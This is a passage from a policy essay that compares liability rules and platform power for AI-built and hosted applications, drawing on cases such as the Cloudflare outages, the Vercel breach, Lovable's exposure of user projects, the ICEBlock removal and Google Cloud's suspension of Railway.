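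The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a private lawsuit. In May 2025 it finalised an order against GoDaddy, one of the largest web hosts. According to the FTC, GoDaddy had advertised good security while failing to keep track of its systems, update software and monitor for attacks. Intruders had reached customers' websites several times between 2019 and 2022. The order imposed no fine, but GoDaddy must now run a full security programme, undergo an outside assessment every two years and stop misrepresenting its security.

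GoDaddy failed at the provider's share of security, so the FTC's order doesn't make hosts responsible for their customers' code. But the FTC also alleged that GoDaddy had promised more security than it delivered. A company that calls its customers' sites "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" takes a similar risk, regardless of who must review the code under its terms.

### The British code for app stores

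The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for app store operators and developers in December 2022, and later gave them until mid-2024 to adopt it. Under the code, stores should check apps for security before accepting them, run a process for reporting flaws, explain rejections to developers, and remove an app within 48 hours of confirming that it is clearly malicious. Developers should follow basic security practices and keep their apps up to date.

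The code would apply to the clinic's phone app but not to its web page, and it doesn't bind hosts or app builders as such. Counting the accepted apps that expose data would measure the code's effect better than only counting the stores that have a vetting process, because Apple had one long before the code. Firehound's list, begun well after the deadline, suggests that vetting still misses open databases.

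### Three liability rules for the clinic

None of these laws was written for an application whose host wrote the code and whose publisher can't read it. Lawmakers could make the publisher alone liable, make the host liable if it ignores a report, or make the app builder liable unless it used safe defaults. The table shows who would pay for each of two leaks under each rule, assuming that the clinic pays whenever Lovable doesn't.

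| Rule | The agent left the patient table open | The agent used safe defaults but misunderstood who may see appointments |
|---|---|---|
| **Publisher alone** | Clinic | Clinic |
| **Host after notice** | Clinic at first, then Lovable if it fails to act | The same |
| **Builder unless it used safe defaults** | Lovable | Clinic |

If only the publisher were liable, a cautious manager might pay for a security review or buy a ready-made booking system from a company with engineers, and either would be a good result. But liability deters only people who know they are taking a risk, and a small clinic may not be able to compensate 412 patients. Lovable would also have little reason to improve its agent beyond protecting its reputation. European law already gives publishers most of the responsibility for personal data, yet Crissy Field found thousands of Lovable sites that appeared to expose it.

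Making hosts liable once they have been notified of a flaw would give Lovable a strong reason to respond to reports. When Taimur Khan reported the leaking exam application, Lovable closed the ticket without a response, according to The Next Web, which could have been expensive under this rule. But the rule depends on someone reporting the flaw, and the first person to find it may steal the data instead. The rule could also discourage Lovable from scanning applications for flaws, if scan results counted as notice.

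The rule would also cause excessive blocking. Suppose a court would award each patient $500, or $206,000 in total, and Lovable earns $300 a year from the clinic. Ignoring a complaint that has only a 1% chance of being right costs Lovable an average of $2,060, while suspending the clinic costs it $300 a year. Suspension is the less expensive choice whenever the chance is above about one in 700. A rival clinic could exploit this by sending a false complaint. Penalties for false reports would help, and so would letting the host satisfy the rule by closing one table while it investigates.

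The third rule would put pressure on the company that can prevent the most common mistakes. To avoid liability, Lovable would make new tables private by default, have its agent limit patients to their own records, and keep evidence that it had done so. If the manager wanted to make a table public, Lovable would ask her in plain words and record her answer. If the law defined a safe default by what a stranger can actually read, Lovable would no longer benefit from a scan that checks only whether an access rule exists.

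App builders might respond to strict liability by refusing whole categories of customer. Lovable's standard terms already exclude sensitive data, and it could enforce that exclusion by rejecting every request that mentions patients. The manager might then go back to a paper diary, which would be safe, or find a less careful builder. Insurance could make refusal less likely. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Lovable became the first coding-agent platform certified under AIUC-1, a standard whose certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's. An insurer that has to pay for leaks has a reason to examine the defaults. However, the certificate is aimed at large companies' purchasing departments and may not help a clinic on a $25 plan.

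The rule also gives a builder no reason to do more than the law requires. If the law requires only closed tables and access rules for each row, Lovable could comply with an access rule that lets patients read each other's appointments. Builder liability is also hard to apply when a programmer uses Claude Code and picks the database separately, because no single company chose both the code and the settings.

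For applications like the clinic's, the third rule is the best starting point, because Lovable can change a default for everyone at once, while the manager can't check the default even on her own application. A duty to act after notice should supplement the rule, to cover flaws that safe defaults miss. The manager should still be responsible for what she can judge, such as whether the form needs to ask the reason for a visit and whether she told the agent truthfully who should see the answers.

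## Outages, breaches and power over what may be published

If Lovable were accountable for its defaults, the clinic would be safer on most days but would depend more on Lovable and its suppliers. A platform can fail and take its customers offline, suffer a breach, or misuse its power over what people publish. All three happened between October 2025 and May 2026.

### How a firewall improvement took sites offline

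On 5 December 2025, two days after React2Shell became public, Cloudflare was still strengthening its firewall against the flaw. Cloudflare (2025) describes how this work caused an outage:

1. The firewall holds the contents of each request in memory while it inspects them. Cloudflare began raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the most that Next.js accepts by default, and introduced the change gradually.
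2. Engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they decided to switch it off.
3. They used a different system for this, one that sends a setting to every server within seconds.
4. On servers running Cloudflare's older software, the program skipped the test rules as instructed but then looked for their results. There were none, so it returned an error page in response to almost every request.

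The fault had been in the code for years but had never been triggered, because nobody had switched off a rule of that type. The change went out at 8:47 UTC, about when a clinic in Ireland would have been opening for the day. Automatic alerts followed three minutes later, and service was back to normal at 9:12.

The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP (web) traffic. About 20.5% of websites used Cloudflare as a proxy that month, according to ilert's *Cloudflare*, so if the affected sites had typical amounts of traffic, they made up about 6% of all websites. Only customers using Cloudflare's managed firewall rules were affected.

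Data centres fail for many reasons unrelated to security controls. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) lists drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and overheating at another in May. Cloudflare's outage is more relevant here because the control itself caused it. A control also caused a longer Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025, when an automatic update to the company's bot detection stopped traffic for about two hours and ten minutes.

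### The "Fail Small" plan

Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan called "Fail Small". Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees and then free customers, and automatically reversed a release if errors rose. It had not done this for changes to settings, so the November and December outages spread worldwide within seconds. The plan was to stage those changes too, make each service cope when another fails, and give engineers emergency access to their tools. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. In November, some customers also couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down.

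Cloudflare aimed to finish the work by the end of March 2026 and reported completion in May. Most settings changes now go out in stages and are reversed automatically if they cause errors. Cloudflare also built backup access to 18 important internal services and rehearsed an emergency with more than 200 staff. It says the work would have prevented both outages. That is believable for the December outage, because the faulty setting would have reached only a small share of servers before errors triggered a reversal.

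The record since then is mixed but fairly encouraging. On 20 February, while the work was still under way, another of Cloudflare's own changes cut some customers off from the internet (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). On 26 November, Cloudflare's dashboard partly failed, but cached files and security features kept working (outages.live, 2026, *Cloudflare*). The plan was meant to limit failures to about that size, but one incident can't show that it succeeded.

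Releasing changes in stages has two drawbacks. It delays protection, which matters when attackers are already at work, though Cloudflare would have lost nothing by switching off its testing tool gradually. It also exposes some customers to bad changes before others. On Cloudflare's service for running applications, free customers get changes first, so a small clinic on a free plan would be among the first to go down, in effect testing changes for paying companies.

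### Letting traffic through or blocking it

A platform also has to decide what happens to requests when a control stops working. Cloudflare now tries to fall back on the last settings that worked. If it can't, each service either lets requests through unchecked (failing open) or refuses them (failing closed).

Failing open would clearly have been better in November. Websites would have let in a few more bots for two hours, but they would have stayed online. December is a harder case because the firewall was protecting sites from an attack that could take over a server. During the React2Shell attacks, Vercel blocked 2.3 million attempts on vulnerable applications in one 24-hour period. At that rate, a firewall that failed open for 25 minutes would have let through about 40,000 attempts.

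However, most websites behind Cloudflare didn't run a vulnerable version of Next.js, so blocking their traffic protected nobody. The ideal firewall would fail closed only for vulnerable sites. A host like Vercel could do this because it knows which version each application uses, but a company that only passes traffic along usually doesn't know this.

The clinic needs some controls to fail open and others to fail closed. If the spam filter on its booking form breaks, the form should keep working, because a few junk bookings do little harm. If the check on who may read appointments breaks, the database should refuse everyone, because a short interruption is better than giving 412 patients' details to a stranger. Attackers may also try to overload a control that they know fails open. Under Cloudflare's plan, some services would probably let customers choose the setting, but the clinic's manager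 could hardly make that choice for a firewall, so she would be left with the default.

### The break-in at Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel disclosed that an attacker had reached its customers' stored keys. The attack began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. Trend Micro (2026) traces it to malware that infected Context.ai in about February. The employee had connected the tool to a work Google account through OAuth, and the attacker used that connection to take over the account. The attacker then got into the employee's Vercel account and Vercel's internal systems, according to Vercel (2026).

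The attacker read environment variables that Vercel customers had not marked as "sensitive", a mark that prevents anyone from reading a variable back later. Environment variables are the settings an application loads when it starts, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel says this affected a limited subset of customers, and later found a small number of further accounts, but its bulletin gives no total.

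Stored keys make a host an attractive target because one break-in can open many databases. Suppose the clinic's tool ran on Vercel and its secret Supabase key was stored as an ordinary variable. Someone who stole the key could read every patient's record without attacking the clinic or Supabase, regardless of the row-level rules. A firewall in front of the website wouldn't receive the request. Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project doesn't disable a stolen key. They have to replace the key at the service that issued it.

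Many Vercel customers had not used the safe option of marking their environment variables "sensitive". Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults for these variables. It also confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that the attacker had not altered the packages Vercel publishes. One of these is Next.js, and an altered version could have spread to sites on every host. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

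### Lovable's missing ownership check

For weeks in early 2026, any logged-in Lovable user could retrieve other people's projects because the company's systems didn't check who owned them. Ramirez (2026), in *Lovable API Flaw Exposes Sensitive User Project Data*, reports that a free account was enough to read source code, database credentials and the complete chats in which users had described their applications. A researcher retrieved real people's names and employers from a Danish non-profit's project.

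Lovable first denied suffering a breach and blamed unclear documentation about what "public" meant. Later the same day it apologised and said that a February change to its permission system had mistakenly made the chats of public projects visible again, according to The Stack (2026). Researchers maintained that private projects were exposed too.

The two sides also disagree about the delay. According to CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*, Lovable says that HackerOne, which handles its vulnerability reports, closed the reports because HackerOne's staff thought the chats were meant to be visible. The researcher says that Lovable accepted the first report, filed on 3 March, and then protected only new projects. In his test on 20 April, the system blocked access to a new project but returned the full source code of an older one by the same developer. Whichever account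 of the reports is right, his test is good evidence that the protection was incomplete. Supabase left old tables open to avoid breaking working applications, but Lovable could have hidden one customer's code from another without breaking much.

This exposure complicates the case for using app builders as enforcement points. The chat Lovable uses to check the clinic's access rules may also contain a password the manager pasted in while trying to fix an error. A platform that scans its customers' applications has a list of the ones with unrepaired flaws, which would be very useful to a thief. Platforms should therefore delete what they no longer need for a check and replace long-lasting keys with ones that expire within about an hour.

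### The removal of ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people anonymously report sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. On 2 October 2025 Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, said, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app," and that Apple had done so. The statement appears in the *Amended Complaint* (2026) of the app's developer, Joshua Aaron, who is suing Bondi and other officials. Bondi argued that such apps put officers at risk, according to Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan (2025).

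Apple's notice to Aaron cited "objectionable content". According to AppleInsider, Apple told the makers of several such apps that it had information from law enforcement that the apps violated guideline 1.1.1, which prohibits defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content. That rule poorly matches the government's stated concern, officers' safety. Google removed a similar app but said the Justice Department had not approached it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps* (2025).

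American officials may criticise an app and try to persuade a company to drop it, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce the company. Lawyers call this kind of pressure "jawboning". Calvert (2026) writes in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* that another such lawsuit was bound to follow the Supreme Court's two jawboning rulings in 2024. In *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government argues that nobody threatened Apple, which had its own reasons to remove the app. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for the case shows no ruling as of mid-November 2026.

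A parallel case in Chicago concerns Eyes Up, an app for posting videos and information about ICE activity, and a Facebook group with a similar purpose. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Luis Alonso wrote that officials had "coerced" Apple and Facebook into removing them, according to Law & Crime. Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers* reports that he found the creators likely to win, so the decision is preliminary. Even if they win, the app will have been missing from the store for months.

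The government got ICEBlock removed within a day, without a new law or a court order, because a single company controlled how people could get it. Any security check that hosting platforms build would give officials another way to get software blocked by pressuring a company.

### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

A company can also withdraw service by mistake. On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended the account of the hosting platform Railway in an automated action that affected many other accounts. Google restored access within minutes, according to Railway's incident report (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). But Railway's disks, machines and network connections each had to recover separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

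Railway also runs its own machines and rents some from Amazon, and those kept working. However, the system Railway's network used to locate each application was on Google's servers. When the stored copies of those locations expired, every application on Railway became unreachable. As Railway recovered, its systems sent GitHub so many requests that GitHub began to refuse them, which blocked some customers from logging in.

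Railway had about 10 million services, APIs and databases at the time, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). TechRadar also learned that Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway says it received no warning. Google has not publicly explained why it suspended Railway, according to InfoQ (2026), so outsiders can't tell which version is right.

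Railway at least had an account manager at Google to contact. The owner of SSLMate, a much smaller customer, writes on agwa.name that he appealed a suspension on a Friday and got an automated message on Sunday saying Google had now suspended all his access. Google restored it on Monday but never told him what had caused the suspension. His access came back shortly after his complaint reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News, and the clinic's manager probably couldn't attract that kind of attention.

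### Neutral infrastructure and responsible hosts

One response to these cases is that hosting should be neutral, like electricity, with hosts serving every customer until a court orders them to stop. Officials would gain less by pressuring a company that never removed anything on its own judgment. Neutrality is especially attractive for companies far from the application, because their controls are less precise. If miners were using a few of Railway's applications, Railway could have stopped only those, whereas Google's suspension took down all of Railway's applications.

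The first argument for holding hosts responsible is that a host that knowingly keeps a fake bank page online while a court considers the matter is helping the criminal collect passwords. A host with millions of customers also can't send every phishing page to a judge. Stark Industries, a host whose servers Russian state hackers used, is an example of the kind of business that can grow when a provider asks its customers no questions.

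Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Anyone can test whether a stranger can read the clinic's patient records, and the result doesn't depend on the tester's politics, so hosts should act on such findings themselves. Whether an app endangers officers or informs the public is a political question, and a government that wants the app removed should have to persuade a court, where the developer can respond.

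This division doesn't settle every case. ICEBlock and the tracker that a man uses to follow his former partner both reveal where somebody is without needing a security flaw. A host can reasonably treat them differently, since the tracker secretly follows a private person everywhere, while ICEBlock reports sightings of public officials at work. But this requires judging their purposes, and the host may be wrong. To act on such a judgment, it should therefore need stronger evidence, such as a victim's complaint or a sales page that advertises secret tracking, than it needs to close an open table.

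### Platforms that sell their own app builder

Vercel sells both the tools that build applications and the servers that run them, as SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) notes. It therefore decides whether to publish work by its own agent, v0, and by competitors' agents. It could be lenient with v0 to avoid admitting that v0 makes mistakes, or strict with competitors to make their tools look unreliable. Apple faced suspicion of similar bias when it held back Replit's updates while selling its own programming tool.

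There is no public evidence that Vercel does either, and its block on vulnerable versions of Next.js did stop a website that v0 had built, though one website is limited evidence. Vercel could publish the share of deployments it blocks from each agent, but a lower share for v0 might only mean that v0 writes safer code. An auditor could get a clearer answer by submitting identical flawed applications, half through v0 and half through a competitor's agent, and comparing what Vercel blocks.

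Lovable has a different conflict of interest. Its scanner checks access rules that its own agent wrote, so every serious finding is evidence against its product. A strict scanner would also make new customers wait longer to see a working application online. Having a different company check the code would reduce this conflict, but that company would not have the chat that explains what the customer wanted.

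### Competition cases over cloud services

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The word here means a company that many businesses depend on to reach their customers, whereas Kraakman uses it for someone who can stop misconduct. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that the two are the EU's largest cloud providers and that their proprietary features make it hard for businesses to switch. They have six months to comply. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* says the law lets the Commission enforce rules such as unbundling services and making them work with competitors' products.

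*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft complained the Commission had ignored Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft has an obvious interest in making that complaint, but Google Cloud's suspension of Railway gives it some support. The decision also leaves out Cloudflare, Vercel, Supabase and Lovable, which apply most of the controls on agent-built software.

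Britain has been more cautious. In July 2025 an inquiry at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules in cloud services. Macfarlanes (2026) reports that in March 2026 the CMA decided against that investigation for now and would investigate Microsoft's business software instead. The CMA also accepted commitments from both companies on working with competitors' products and on the fees they charge customers for moving data out. Tech Policy Press (2026) notes that these commitments are not binding.

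Easier switching would mainly help honest customers with years of data leave a bad host. It would also let customers leave when a platform blocks them, but this would do little to weaken platform controls, because phishers already move easily and careless publishers seldom leave over a security check.

### What each remedy would have changed

The table compares six common proposals with what happened in the five cases.

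| | Cloudflare outage | Vercel breach | Lovable exposure | ICEBlock removal | Railway suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staged rollouts** | Much smaller | No change | No change | No change | Possibly avoided |
| **Published rules** | No change | No change | No change | Little change | Little change |
| **Independent appeal** | No change | No change | Possibly shorter | Possibly reversed | Too slow |
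| **Transparency reports** | No change | No change | No change | Pressure visible, but later | Cause visible, but later |
| **Portable applications** | Shorter for prepared customers | No change | No change | Little change | Shorter for prepared customers |
| **Common standards** | No change | Possibly smaller | Possibly avoided | Possibly worse | No change |

Staged rollouts work when a bad change produces errors that a computer can count. Lovable's change in February produced no such errors because its systems successfully answered each request for somebody else's chat, so a monitor watching for errors would have let the rollout continue. A test that logs in as one user and requests another's project would have caught the problem. Google, however, could have staged its suspensions as Cloudflare now stages its settings. If it had started with small accounts and required a person to approve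 suspending any customer that hosts others, someone might have noticed the mistake before it reached Railway.

Published rules did little to protect ICEBlock, because Apple had rules and cited one. They would offer more protection if a platform also had to say which part of an application broke the rule. Apple would then have had to point to something mean-spirited in ICEBlock or admit that its real reason was the officers' safety.

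An independent appeal suits slow disputes. A reviewer outside Apple could have asked for that explanation, and officials would have had less influence over someone with no phone sales at stake. The owner of SSLMate would have had a person to talk to before Monday. Researchers could use a similar appeal when a platform closes their report, since a second opinion in March might have ended Lovable's exposure weeks earlier. Railway needed a warning beforehand instead, because it was down for hours even though it got its account back in minutes.

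Transparency reports show how often a platform removes things and at whose request. The public learned of the demand to Apple only because Bondi announced it, so these reports should count informal requests from officials as well as court orders, and name the agency that made each request. The reports come too late to help the developer, but they would let a court or a journalist see a pattern.

Being able to move an application to another host helps customers who have prepared. One Railway customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, according to InfoQ, but that was a company running business software. The clinic's manager could ask an agent to move her tool, but she couldn't have logged in to get her data during the outage, so she would have needed a recent copy somewhere else. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the account of an Australian investment fund worth $124 billion, and the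 fund recovered only because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). An app builder could send each customer a copy of their data every week. Moving would not have helped Vercel's customers, because a stolen key works wherever the application runs.

Common standards would let many hosts apply the same check, so that protection doesn't depend on one company. A standard could require hosts to treat every stored key as sensitive unless the customer says otherwise, and to test whether one customer can read another's projects. But if hosts also adopted common content rules, an app like ICEBlock would have nowhere to go. Standards should therefore cover results that anyone can test, and each company should build its own system to meet them. Many companies installed firewall rules against React2Shell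 in the same week. When Cloudflare's software failed on 5 December, the others kept running because they didn't share its code.
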